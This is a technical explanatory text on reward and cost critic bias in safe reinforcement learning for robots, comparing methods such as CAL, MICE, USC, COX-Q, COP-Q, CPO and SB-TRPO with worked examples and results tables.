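| FastDSAC (2026) | Layer, in one group of tasks | Minimum | Normal distribution | No |
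| FlashSAC (2026) | Batch and others | Minimum, as in SAC | Categorical | No |

The evidence for distributional critics is more consistent. FastTD3 performed better with a distributional critic in most cases. In *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), removing either the distributional critic or the two-critic minimum clearly hurt performance on three locomotion tasks, and removing both hurt it most. *Dual-Flow Reinforcement Learning with State-Aware Exploration* (2026) reports faster learning and higher returns with a distributional critic on a trotting dog and a running humanoid. These comparisons measured returns, so they do not establish that the critics' values were more accurate. The gains may have come from smoother training instead.

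### How to choose

For a humanoid or legged robot in a fast simulator, a sensible starting point is to average two categorical critics with layer normalisation. Without normalisation, taking their minimum is the safer default. Quantile critics such as TQC's are less suitable here because they needed too much computation with large batches in the FastSAC experiments. On hardware, where data are scarce, REDQ with five to ten critics is worth the extra computation.

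The engineer should then train the same controller with the minimum and with the mean, using several seeds, and measure both the return and the critic's error for the actor's own actions:

- If the estimates are too high and the measured return has stalled, strengthen the correction by switching to the minimum, raising M or dropping more atoms.
- If they are too low and the robot has settled on a timid gait, weaken it.
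- If the critics agree but are all wrong, none of these settings will help much. The critics need data from the states where they fail.

A setting with a small, even underestimate can be better than one whose errors average zero but vary widely between actions.

### Dangers the reward leaves out

A better reward critic helps the robot earn more reward, which improves safety only if the reward reflects the danger. In the speed example, an actor with a perfect reward critic and no cost limit would drive past people at full speed. A pessimistic critic that underestimated the value of every speed by 3, or by half, would still rate full speed highest.

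Real controllers have similar problems. FastTD3 trained a simulated G1 with a reward that produces a natural gait under PPO, but the robot learned abrupt arm movements that made its gait unusable on hardware. Stronger penalties fixed the problem. On the basketball task, FastDSAC earned about twice FastTD3's return by bouncing the ball off the robot's torso. Xue and colleagues note that the strategy with the highest return may not be the one people intended. For the stair-climbing G1, Kim and colleagues built some dangers into the reward by penalizing hard footfalls, joints beyond their limits, and contact by any part of the body other than the feet.

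Taking the minimum of two reward critics lowers the estimate only where the critics disagree. It does not serve as a warning of danger, because both critics can fail to reflect a danger that is absent from their data. If the designer gives collisions a separate cost, the cost critic needs the opposite correction, because the minimum would make the robot's actions look safer than they are.

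## Making the cost critic err on the side of caution

A cost critic does the most harm when its estimates are too low, because the actor is then trained on estimates that make dangerous actions seem safe. The usual remedy is to raise the estimates deliberately. Deciding where to raise them and by how much is harder, because a robot whose critic rates every action as dangerous may stop moving.

### Why cost estimates come out too low

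When the Lagrange multiplier λ is above zero, the actor improves its objective by moving to actions with lower estimated cost. Some of these actions really are safer, but others merely have a negative error. Wu and colleagues express this as an inequality. If the critic's errors average zero for every action, then

E[min Q̂(s, a)] ≤ min Q(s, a)

where Q is the true cost, Q̂ is the estimate, and each minimum is over actions. To see why, let a* be the action with the lowest true cost. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for a*, which is correct on average. This is the mirror image of the maximisation bias in reward critics, and bootstrapping spreads it in the same way.

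If λ is zero, the actor ignores cost and has no tendency to pick actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The bias is therefore strongest when λ is high, which is usually when the robot has been exceeding its cost limit.

As with reward, new data mainly correct the errors that lead the robot to try an action. For cost, those are underestimates, and the data that correct them may come from an accident. Overestimates can last because they lead the robot to avoid the action.

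Wu and colleagues measured the underestimation in SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. Gao and colleagues also found it in two on-policy methods: CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which restricts the size of each policy update, and PID-Lagrangian, which sets λ from the current excess cost, its running total and its rate of increase. The inequality may not fully explain these results, because the critics in both methods estimate the value of a state and never take a minimum over actions. A new network's outputs also tend to start near zero, so the network underestimates any substantial cost until it has learned that cost.

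### Why the level of the estimate matters

In the example of the robot that chooses its speed, the true cost is 20a² and the limit is 5, so the fastest permitted speed is 0.5 m/s. Suppose the critic estimates 16a² instead. Training then settles at 0.56 m/s, where the estimated cost is 5 but the true cost is 6.25. Between 0.5 and 0.56 m/s, the robot is over the limit but the multiplier λ falls. λ ends up at 0.56, above the correct 0.5, so a high multiplier does not show that the robot meets its limit.

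Even a constant error has this effect. If the critic estimates 20a² − 1.25, it ranks all speeds correctly and gets every slope right, but training still settles at 0.56 m/s.

One way to avoid this is to update λ from measured cost and use the critic only to train the actor. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) updates λ from the average cost of training episodes. In the speed example, this brings the robot to 0.5 m/s with either faulty critic. But it corrects only the average, so the critic's estimates can still be too low near people and too high elsewhere. It also works poorly for rare accidents. If one episode in 1,000 ends in a collision, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no collisions, and λ falls after each of these batches.

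The limit itself must be in the right units. Engineers usually state it as a total per episode, while the critic estimates a discounted sum. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, convert a limit for an episode of T steps with

d = d_episode × (1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ))

For their navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 10 over 400 steps and γ = 0.975, this gives d = 1. Comparing the critic's estimate with 10 would allow about ten times the intended cost. The formula assumes that cost arises evenly over the episode.

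### An upper confidence bound on cost

Wu and colleagues' method, CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), trains several cost critics and replaces the single estimate with an upper confidence bound:

Q_UCB = mean of the critics' estimates + k × their standard deviation

The bound is higher where the critics disagree, so the actor needs a larger safety margin there. If one critic estimates 16a² and another 22a², their mean is 19a² and their standard deviation is 3a². The table shows the effect of k.

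| k | Cost estimate used | Fastest permitted speed | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19a² | 0.51 m/s | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 20.5a² | 0.49 m/s | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 22a² | 0.48 m/s | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 25a² | 0.45 m/s | 4.0 | 4.5 |

With two critics, k = 1 gives the higher of the two estimates, whereas TD3 takes the lower. TD3 uses this minimum in the critics' training targets, where its effect can build up from step to step. CAL instead trains each cost critic towards its own slow copy, without the margin. Only the actor and the multiplier use the raised estimate, so the margin is added just once.

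The bound can't correct an error that all the critics share. If they estimate 16a² and 17a², k would have to be 7 to reach the true cost. Wu and colleagues found a related problem in PointButton2, a navigation task where a robot must press the right button while avoiding obstacles. Early in training, even the raised estimate did not exceed the true cost. They attribute this to how rarely costs occur in that task.

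CAL used k = 0.5 in all but one of the benchmark tasks, with four critics for the walking and running robots and six for navigation. With k = 0, violations were much more frequent, and on two of the button tasks the robot never learned to meet the limit. Raising k generally lowered the cost, but setting it too high also limited the reward. The number of critics mattered less, though extra critics helped more on a harder task.

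### Correcting the multiplier's delay

The multiplier λ adjusts slowly, so the policy is usually unsafe while λ is still small and too cautious once λ has grown large (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026, *CSPO*). Training can swing back and forth between the two.

CAL reduces these swings with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the objective:

R − λ(C − d) − (κ/2)(C − d)²

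Here R is the estimated reward, C is the raised cost estimate and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The actor's update is the same as in the ordinary method, but with λ replaced by

max(0, λ + κ(C − d))

This effective multiplier rises as soon as the estimated cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost drops below it. In the speed example with a correct critic, the ordinary method with λ = 0.25 lets the robot drive at 1 m/s, at a cost of 20. Adding the extra term with κ = 0.1 lowers the best speed at the same λ to 0.58 m/s and the cost to 6.8. If λ has risen too far, to 1, the ordinary method slows the robot to 0.25 m/s, while the augmented version keeps it at 0.34 m/s. The extra term is zero at the limit, so both versions end at 0.5 m/s.

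The squared penalty corrects delay but not bias. With the faulty estimate of 16a², the robot would still settle at 0.56 m/s, only more smoothly. Wu and colleagues argue that a steadier policy also improves the critics, because the robot gathers more data near its final behaviour and the critics' disagreement shrinks. On the two tasks they checked, disagreement fell towards zero and the raised estimate approached the measured cost.

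Performance oscillated severely without the squared penalty, and reward improved slowly when the penalty was too strong. The right strength depends on the scale of the costs and rewards. CAL set it to 10 for most tasks, 100 for the four-legged Ant and 1,000 for HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

CSPO, an on-policy method based on PPO, adds its penalty only while the robot exceeds the limit. It divides the penalty by the squared norm of the cost's gradient with respect to the actor's weights. This makes the correction smaller when a small change in the policy would change the cost a lot, so the correction is less likely to overshoot.

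CAL clearly outperformed other off-policy methods on all the benchmark tasks when data were limited. It also matched the reward of the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples. On most tasks, CAL made about 20 updates per environment step, more than the competing methods. When Wu and colleagues gave the other off-policy methods more updates on two tasks, their rewards improved but their constraint satisfaction did not.

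The only test outside simulation was on an advertising platform, where each bidding policy ran for a week before it could learn from the results. CAL had the lowest violation rates in the third and fourth weeks, but those rates were still 18% and 17%. A company that updates a fleet of robots only between deployments would face the same delay.

### Raising every estimate, or planning for bad luck

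Conservative Safety Critics, an earlier method, penalises the critic for giving low cost estimates to the policy's new actions. Bethell and colleagues explain that this raises cost estimates across the whole range of states and actions. The higher estimates guard against danger missing from the data, but they also make harmless actions look costly.

If the penalty added 3 to the estimate at every speed in the example, the robot could drive no faster than 0.32 m/s, where the true cost is 2. If it added more than 5, the estimate would exceed the limit even when the robot stood still, and a multiplier driven by that estimate would keep rising indefinitely.

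Worst-case SAC guards against random variation in cost rather than the critic's lack of knowledge. It replaces the expected cost with the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. It would rule out the stop-and-sprint robot, whose average cost of 5 meets the limit, because the worst tenth of its outcomes all cost 20.

This measure protects against rare accidents less than its name suggests. If a collision costs 1 and happens once in 1,000 episodes, the worst tenth of episodes contains every collision, so its average cost is 0.01, which is just ten times the expected cost of 0.001. If the critic underestimates the collision rate by half, the worst-case figure is also too low by half.

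The original worst-case SAC learns the variance of the cost by bootstrapping. Wu and colleagues found this less stable than using the spread of an ensemble, and suggest that this instability is one reason worst-case SAC did worse than CAL in their tests. A later version of worst-case SAC uses quantile critics instead.

### Adding cost near remembered danger

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), raises the estimate only near states where the robot has already incurred a cost. It works in four steps:

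1. After each round of data collection, store the states that had a positive cost. A random projection compresses each state to fewer numbers while roughly preserving the distances between states.
2. For each new state, find the ten nearest stored states and calculate an extra cost from their distances l: the square root of the sum of ξ/(l² + ξ), with ξ = 0.001.
3. Add the extra cost, times a weight β, to the recorded cost in the critic's target.
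4. Compare the critic's estimate with measured discounted costs. Raise β if the estimate is too low, and reduce it if the estimate is too high.

The extra cost falls quickly with distance. Before normalisation, it is about 3.2 if all ten neighbours are identical to the current state, 0.95 if they are all 0.1 away, and 0.1 if they are all 1 away. The memory keeps only states from the most recent policy. MICE also limits how far each update can move the policy, partly so that these states stay relevant.

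Gao and colleagues trained MICE for ten million steps on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots had a speed limit. MICE exceeded the cost limit much less often in navigation than the methods it was compared with, and stayed within it throughout training on the speed tasks. It earned similar or higher rewards, and its cost critic's error approached zero. Taking the higher of two cost critics' estimates reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it, probably because the two critics' errors were correlated.

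To test whether the memory mattered or any extra cost would do, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered performance, and 5 led to more violations than 3. This is probably because a constant adds the same amount to safe and dangerous actions, so it gives the actor no information about which to avoid. It can only affect the actor by making the policy as a whole appear to exceed the cost limit.

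MICE has two weaknesses. First, the formula for β includes a factor γⁿ, where n is the number of updates. At γ = 0.99, this factor is below 0.01 after 500 updates, so the extra protection fades whether or not the critic has become accurate. Second, the proof that the critic converges to the right values relies on this fading and assumes a finite problem in which the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often.

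Second, the robot must experience danger before the memory can record it. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets when unsafe experience is expensive. On a physical robot, the engineer could also add states from simulated falls or from tests with a padded dummy. Gao and colleagues also note that real cost signals may be noisy, in which case the memory could store states with a high expected future cost instead.

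### When caution stops the robot

The main objection to all these methods is that they can make the robot too cautious to be useful, because overestimating cost shrinks the set of permitted policies. Bethell and colleagues add that a critic with high estimates everywhere has a flat cost surface, so the actor can no longer use its slope to find safer actions.

They measured this in a navigation task by comparing each critic's cost map with the true one. The mean squared error of the slopes was 0.58 for an ordinary cost critic and 1.95 for Conservative Safety Critics. The conservative critic was better at separating hazardous regions from safe ones, but its slopes were a much worse guide for the actor.

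Their own method, USC (uncertain safety critic), had a slope error of 0.10. It applies the conservative penalty selectively. USC estimates how sensitive the critic's weights are to each training record and treats high sensitivity as uncertainty. The penalty grows with the logarithm of this uncertainty and doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. Safe actions with low uncertainty therefore get little extra cost.

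USC also includes a step that is meant to reduce the critic's uncertainty. For the most uncertain records in each batch, it averages the costs of similar records that the critic predicts confidently, then moves the critic's predictions slightly towards that average. This could make the critic underestimate the cost of a narrow hazard between two safe states, so the step needs care near obstacles.

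Two of the printed formulas need checking before anyone uses them. Minimising the printed loss would lower the cost estimates for unfamiliar actions instead of raising them. The averaging step also appears to use one-step costs as targets for a critic that predicts the total cost.

The following results come from ten test runs of each finished policy on two button-pressing tasks. The cost limit was 5 in both.

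| Method | CarButton1: runs completed | CarButton1: average cost | CarButton2: runs completed | CarButton2: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no safety mechanism | 90% | 71.4 | 100% | 31.3 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Ordinary cost critic | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Conservative Safety Critics | 70% | 7.9 | 80% | 14.1 |
| USC | 100% | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 |

The methods with zero cost on CarButton2 never pressed the button, so a cost figure is hard to interpret without the success rate. One of these methods used the ordinary critic, which shows that excess caution doesn't always come from deliberate overestimation. A multiplier that has grown too large can also cause it.

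No method in the full comparison both kept to the limit and completed every run on either task. USC completed every run, but its cost was about three times the limit. Its average cost in these final tests was over the limit on four of the six tasks. The paper's headline reduction of about 40% in safety violations compares USC's training cost on CarButton1 with that of DDPG, which ignores cost. Conservative Safety Critics had a slightly lower training cost than USC on that task. Small differences between methods mean little, because there were only ten runs and costs varied widely.

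Bethell and colleagues compared USC's uncertainty measure with the critic's actual prediction error and found that the error rose almost steadily with the predicted uncertainty.

### Exploring without exceeding the limit

A robot that learns off-policy can also explore optimistically, trying actions that might have a high reward and a low cost. Li and colleagues describe ORAC, which combines this exploration with cautious cost estimates for training. ORAC does not limit the cost of exploration.

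Li, Kooij and Spaan's method, COX-Q, adds such a limit. If the estimated cost is below the limit, the robot shifts its action in the direction that raises an optimistic reward estimate. If the cost is above the limit, COX-Q combines the reward and cost directions and removes any part that would lower the reward or raise the cost. It then shortens the step so that the estimated cost stays within the limit:

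largest step = (d − estimated cost) / rate at which the estimated cost rises

For example, a robot driving at 0.45 m/s has a true cost of 4.05, which rises at a rate of 18 per m/s. The largest step is 0.95/18, or about 0.05 m/s, which brings the robot almost exactly to the permitted speed of 0.5 m/s. With the faulty estimate of 16a², the same rule would allow a speed of 0.57 m/s, where the true cost is about 6.5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends on accurate cost estimates and gives little control early in training. On most tasks, COX-Q also adjusts the maximum step based on recently measured costs.

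To estimate cost, COX-Q reverses the truncated quantile method used for reward critics. It pools the outcomes predicted by five critics and drops the lowest costs instead of the highest rewards. Li and colleagues used this truncation only on the speed-limit tasks. In navigation, where costs and large rewards were rare, truncating too much could slow learning, so they kept all the outcomes and trained the actor on a worst-case estimate instead.

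COX-Q's critics became accurate during navigation training, while the other methods were either too cautious or unstable. Its exploration rule made little difference because the reward and cost directions conflicted in fewer than 10% of early steps. The critics still underestimated costs at the start of training, and costs exceeded the limit in both training and testing. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, the main bottleneck is this underestimation rather than exploration.

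They also tested COX-Q in simulated traffic, training each method once and running it 2,000 times in each scenario. The last row shows the number of collisions and departures from the road during training.

| | SAC with multiplier | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: collisions | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Overtaking: ran out of time | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection: collisions | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
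| T-junction: collisions | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| Unsafe events in training, all scenarios | 5,290 | 3,958 | 10,641 | 4,582 |

The version of ORAC in this test also used truncated quantile critics. It had about as few collisions as COX-Q when overtaking, but failed to finish within a minute in 44% of runs. COX-Q had fewer collisions than CAL in every scenario, though CAL had fewer unsafe events during training. The better choice between these two depends on whether training takes place in simulation or on the road.

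None of these policies came close to the stated limit. An unsafe event cost 10 and the limit was 0.01, so before discounting, the limit allowed one event in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had about 50 per 1,000 in the overtaking scenario and 7 at the intersection. Li and colleagues deliberately set the limit low enough that the policy would stay above it and training would always push the policy to reduce cost. The overtaking scenario was also unusually hard because other vehicles changed lanes instantly and without signalling.

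CAL's results also depend on the kind of cost signal. In Wu and colleagues' speed tasks, the cost was the robot's current speed, which gives the critic information at every step. Li and colleagues instead used a cost of 1 above the speed limit and 0 below it. They found that with this signal, CAL's usual 20 updates per step quickly made the policy too cautious, so they reduced the number to one.

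### Linking reward and cost uncertainty

Treating reward and cost separately also causes excess caution. Suppose one critic predicts high reward and low safety for an action, and another predicts the opposite. Taking the lower estimate of each gives low reward and low safety, a combination that neither critic predicted. COP-Q, which Li and colleagues introduced in June 2026, avoids this by measuring how the critics' estimates of reward and safety vary together.

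The method applies the full margin to safety first, then adjusts the margin on reward to allow for the correlation ρ between the two estimates. If safety and reward have equal weight, and higher values of both are better, the estimates become

- safety: mean − 0.71σ_s
- reward: mean − 0.71σ_r(ρ + √(1 − ρ²))

where σ_s and σ_r are the critics' standard deviations. (These formulas assume COP-Q's setting for walking robots.) With no correlation, the margins on safety and reward are both 0.71 standard deviations. For the simulated humanoid, the average correlation early in training was −0.41, which halves the margin on reward and leaves the margin on safety unchanged.

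When the task uses a cost limit, the weights depend on the multiplier λ. The formula raises the cost estimate by λ/√(1 + λ²) of the full margin. This fraction is 0.45 at λ = 0.5 and zero at λ = 0, so COP-Q is least cautious about cost when λ is low. This could be a problem if λ is low because the critics underestimate the cost.

In navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10 per episode, CAL and a simpler method with cautious cost critics had almost no cost but earned low rewards. COP-Q earned much higher rewards while keeping its cost near or below the limit. This result is good evidence that the other methods were more cautious than the task required.

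For walking robots, a fall ended the episode. The table shows the number of falls in 1,000 test episodes, averaged over ten training runs of each method.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate of each, shared critics | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Lower estimate of each, separate critics | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Critic with the lower combined estimate | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
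| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

COP-Q's humanoid fell in 31 episodes, compared with 912 to 970 for the other three methods. The humanoids trained with those three probably never learned to walk properly, since they fell in more than nine episodes out of ten. Li and colleagues describe the two methods that use the lower estimate of each as slow to learn. In the COX-Q experiments, which used the same simulator but different competing methods, no competing humanoid walked fast enough to reach the speed limit.

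The humanoid result therefore shows that COP-Q learned a hard task that the other methods had not, but not that it makes a competent walker 30 times safer. The other robots test that better, because some of the competing methods rarely fell on them. COP-Q's fall counts there were close to the best competitor's: 7 against 16 on Hopper, 13 against 19 on Walker2d, and 23 against 21 on Ant. A fairer humanoid test would train every method until it could walk, then compare falls at the same speed. Even COP-Q's rate of about 3% per episode would be too high for an expensive robot without a harness.

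The way these tests defined safety also helped COP-Q. The safety signal combined a reward for staying upright with a reward for moving forward, and only the penalty for effort was the separate task reward. COP-Q's "safety-first" estimate therefore protected forward progress as well as balance.

When Li and colleagues used only the signal for staying upright, COP-Q was no safer than the method with separate critics, and training became unstable on Hopper and Humanoid. The signal was 1 until a fall, so the critics' safety estimates were almost identical and their small differences were mostly noise. The calculation can magnify this noise. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for safety and 10 for reward, with no correlation, the paper's error bound allows a 1% error in the measured variation to become an error of up to 100% in the margins. This limitation is serious because falls and collisions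 are naturally binary and rare.

### When safety is a reward

COP-Q's walking tests also use a different sign convention from most of this section. They use a survival reward, which counts safe steps, so a cautious estimate is low instead of high as it is for a cost. If the mean survival estimate is 80 and the standard deviation is 5, the cautious value with k = 1 is 75. Using CAL's formula without changing the sign would give 85 and could lead the robot to take too many risks.

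The choice of signal also affects the start of training. If a new critic outputs values near zero, every action looks safe when the critic predicts cost, but the robot seems about to fall when it predicts a survival reward of 1 per step. Survival rewards therefore make an untrained critic cautious, although they do not remove later bias. An engineer should check the sign of the disagreement term with two test states, one safe and one close to a fall, and confirm that greater disagreement makes both look more dangerous.

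### Setting the amount of caution

An engineer can choose k from measurements instead of copying a published value. In test states near hazards, calculate

(measured cost − mean estimate) / standard deviation of the critics

This value is the smallest k that would have covered the true cost in that state. If 90% of the states have a value below 1.2, then k = 1.2 covers 90% of them, apart from sampling noise. In the speed example, critic estimates of 16a² and 22a² give a value of 0.33, so CAL's usual setting of 0.5 is enough. Estimates of 16a² and 17a² give a value of 7, which suggests that the critics share an error. Correcting that error calls for new data rather than a larger k, because a k of 7 would make the robot far too cautious wherever the critics disagree for other reasons.

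It also helps to train with two or three values of k and plot the success rate against the measured cost. If the robot completes more runs at a lower k and the measured cost stays within the limit, the higher k was unnecessarily cautious. If the cost is nearly zero and the robot seldom finishes, the engineer should check whether the critic overestimates cost in safe states and whether the multiplier has stayed high. These comparisons are best made in simulation, because values of k that are too low will cause accidents.

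## Limiting how far the policy can follow a doubtful critic

A second way to guard against critic error is to limit how far the critic's estimates can move the actor, since some of them will be wrong. PPO's clipping is a simple example. If the robot can still gather data, in simulation or on hardware, the limit is usually a maximum distance from the previous policy. If it has to learn from a fixed log, the limit keeps the policy close to the actions in the log.

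### How a trust region works

A trust region is the set of policies within a fixed distance of the current one, and each update must stay inside it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities become more different.

If a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, shifting the mean by Δ produces a divergence of Δ²/(2σ²). A common limit is 0.01, which allows a shift of up to 0.14σ. A robot whose speed varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s could change its average speed by at most 0.007 m/s per update.

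Small policy updates help because the robot gathers new data after each one. If an update makes the policy worse, lower rewards or higher costs appear in the next batch, before the policy has moved much further.

The limit usually applies to the average divergence over the states the robot visits, so the divergence can still be large in rare states. If one state in 10,000 is a near-accident, the divergence there could reach 100 without exceeding an average limit of 0.01.

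### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, combined a trust region with a cost limit. Each update of their method, CPO, looks for the new policy π′ with the highest reward advantage that meets two conditions:

- C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d
- average KL divergence between π′ and π ≤ δ

C(π) is the current policy's expected cost, and A_C is the cost advantage, which is the advantage computed with cost in place of reward. E averages over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would take there. The first condition therefore predicts the new policy's cost from data the robot already has.

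The prediction is inexact because the new policy will visit different states. It has the right value and the right gradient at the current policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, so it is accurate for small changes. Achiam and colleagues proved how far off it can be for larger ones. If the update solves the problem above exactly, then

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

To find ε, average the cost advantage over the new policy's actions in each state and take the largest result, ignoring its sign.

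This worst-case bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the cost can exceed the limit by up to 1,400 times ε, which is 14 if ε is 0.01. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useless once ε reaches about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that subtracts such a margin from the limit in advance and so never breaks it. They chose the trust region instead because the safer update takes very small steps when γ is close to 1.

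To compute an update, CPO approximates reward and cost as linear in the actor's weights and the divergence as quadratic. It solves this simpler problem, then shortens the step until estimates from the sampled data satisfy both the cost limit and the trust region. If no nearby policy can meet the cost limit, a recovery step ignores reward and reduces cost as much as the trust region allows. CPO recalculates the trade-off between reward and cost at every update, so it avoids the delay of a slowly changing Lagrange multiplier.

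In tests with a simulated point robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, CPO kept the cost close to the limit for most of training. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot the limit. When the four-legged robot learned to run, the Lagrangian method's cost spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough.

### Why the bound can fail in practice

The bound assumes exact costs and advantages, but CPO has to estimate both. Division by 1 − γ magnifies any error in the advantages. At γ = 0.99, if the estimated cost advantages of the new policy's actions are too low by 0.01 on average, the predicted cost is too low by 1. The final check on the step doesn't catch this, because it uses the same estimates.

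Gao and colleagues measured underestimation in CPO's cost critic, so it is a realistic worry. But they measured the level of the estimates, and CPO depends on differences in estimated cost between actions, so their result does not show how far off CPO's cost predictions are.

Measuring C(π) from new episodes limits the damage from critic error. Suppose the robot that chooses its speed drives at 0.45 m/s, with a measured cost of 4.05, and its critic estimates the cost as 16a² instead of 20a². The critic's slope is too shallow, so without a trust region CPO would let the robot speed up to 0.52 m/s, where the true cost is 5.3. The next measurement would reveal the excess, and CPO would slow the robot down. With the trust region, the robot could exceed the permitted 0.5 m/s by at most 0.007 m/s before CPO corrected it.

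Like a multiplier based on measured cost, this safeguard works poorly for rare accidents. Achiam and colleagues suggest building in a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. In their tests, this almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, but the model can be wrong about rare events too. Physical robots trained with CPO often still need separate safeguards during training and deployment, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns about those trained with Lagrangian methods.

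### Reserving part of each update for safety

When the cost limit is zero, CPO can also learn to avoid states it should pass through. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example in which the best route passes through a state with one dangerous action and one safe, rewarding action. The quickest way to reduce cost is to stop entering that state, so CPO never learns to act safely there. Similarly, a robot might learn to avoid a corridor with people in it when it could have driven through slowly. Lagrangian methods also have difficulty with a limit of zero, because cost can never fall below the limit and the multiplier can therefore only rise.

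SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the possible cost reduction:

1. Find the step within the trust region that raises reward the most, and the step that lowers cost the most.
2. Multiply the second step's predicted cost reduction by the safety bias β, which is between 0 and 1. The result is the required reduction.
3. Mix the two steps, using only as much of the cost step as the requirement demands.
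4. Shorten the mixed step if the sampled data indicate that it leaves the trust region or raises the cost.

For example, suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, the update must lower the cost by 1.5, so it is one-sixth reward step and five-sixths cost step. If the reward step lowered the cost by 1.5 on its own, the update would be the reward step alone.

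Setting β to 1 gives CPO. Wagner and colleagues proved that for smaller values, the policy converges to the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward available at that cost. The proof assumes exact calculations and a finite number of states and actions.

They then trained simulated robots for 20 million steps on seven tasks, with five seeds, a cost limit of zero and β = 0.75. In the table, a safe episode has no violations, and the average reward counts unsafe episodes as zero.

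| Task | SB-TRPO: safe episodes | SB-TRPO: reward | CPO: safe episodes | CPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.33 | 77% | −1.2 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.38 | 93% | −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 |
| Hopper with speed limit | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Swimmer with speed limit | 98% | 48 | 99% | −3.8 |

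SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on every task, while CPO did so on only two. But about a third of SB-TRPO's episodes on the two Goal tasks contained a violation, roughly twice CPO's share. None of the 11 methods compared was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks.

Critic error can't explain SB-TRPO's violations, because the version in the table has no critic and calculates advantages directly from measured returns. Wagner and colleagues also tested a version with a learned critic, which earned more reward but was less safe at the same β. Raising β to 0.8 gave it a balance of reward and safety similar to that of the version without a critic. They attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

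### Actions missing from the log

Trust regions depend on new data to reveal mistakes. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns entirely from a fixed log, so it gets no new data. This suits robots for which trial and error is dangerous or expensive, but it removes the main way to correct critic error.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two DDPG agents at the same time on the simulated Hopper. Both learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but only the first controlled the robot. The second did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. When the first agent overestimated an action, it tried that action and the resulting data corrected the estimate. The second agent's overestimates were corrected only if the first happened to make the same mistake.

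Even an agent trained on a million steps from an expert policy soon chose actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

The critic's estimate can be arbitrary for an action missing from the log. Fujimoto and colleagues proved this for critics that store each value in a table. Such a critic learns the correct values for a different problem, in which every unlogged action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the table's initial value for that action. A neural network instead extrapolates from similar actions, which may be no better.

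Suppose a log for the speed example covers only speeds from 0 to 0.4 m/s, and the critic fits a straight line to the true cost of 20a². The line stays within about 0.5 of the true cost at the logged speeds. But the line reaches the cost limit of 5 at 0.69 m/s, where the true cost is 9.6.

Giving more weight to the records that best match the new policy cannot recreate actions that the log does not contain, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out.

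### BCQ, conservative Q-learning and TD3+BC

Three early methods introduced the main remedies, which *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarises.

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which restricts the policy to actions close to those in the log. One network learns to generate actions like the logged ones, and a second adjusts them within a small range. The policy then takes the candidate that the critic scores highest. For finite problems without randomness, they proved that the table-based version does at least as well, from any logged state, as the policy that produced the log.

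Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the critic instead. It adds a penalty to the critic's training loss:

weight × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions)

Minimising this lowers the estimates for actions the policy is likely to choose and raises them for actions in the log. The policy therefore becomes less likely to choose actions that are missing from the log. For a cost critic, the signs must be reversed, as in Conservative Safety Critics.

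TD3+BC leaves the critic alone and holds the actor near the log. (BC stands for behaviour cloning, which means imitating the logged actions.) For a logged action a, the actor chooses a′ to maximise

wQ(s, a′) − |a′ − a|²

where w is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values. At the best a′, the pull of the critic balances the pull of the log, which gives

a′ = a + (w/2) × the critic's slope at a′

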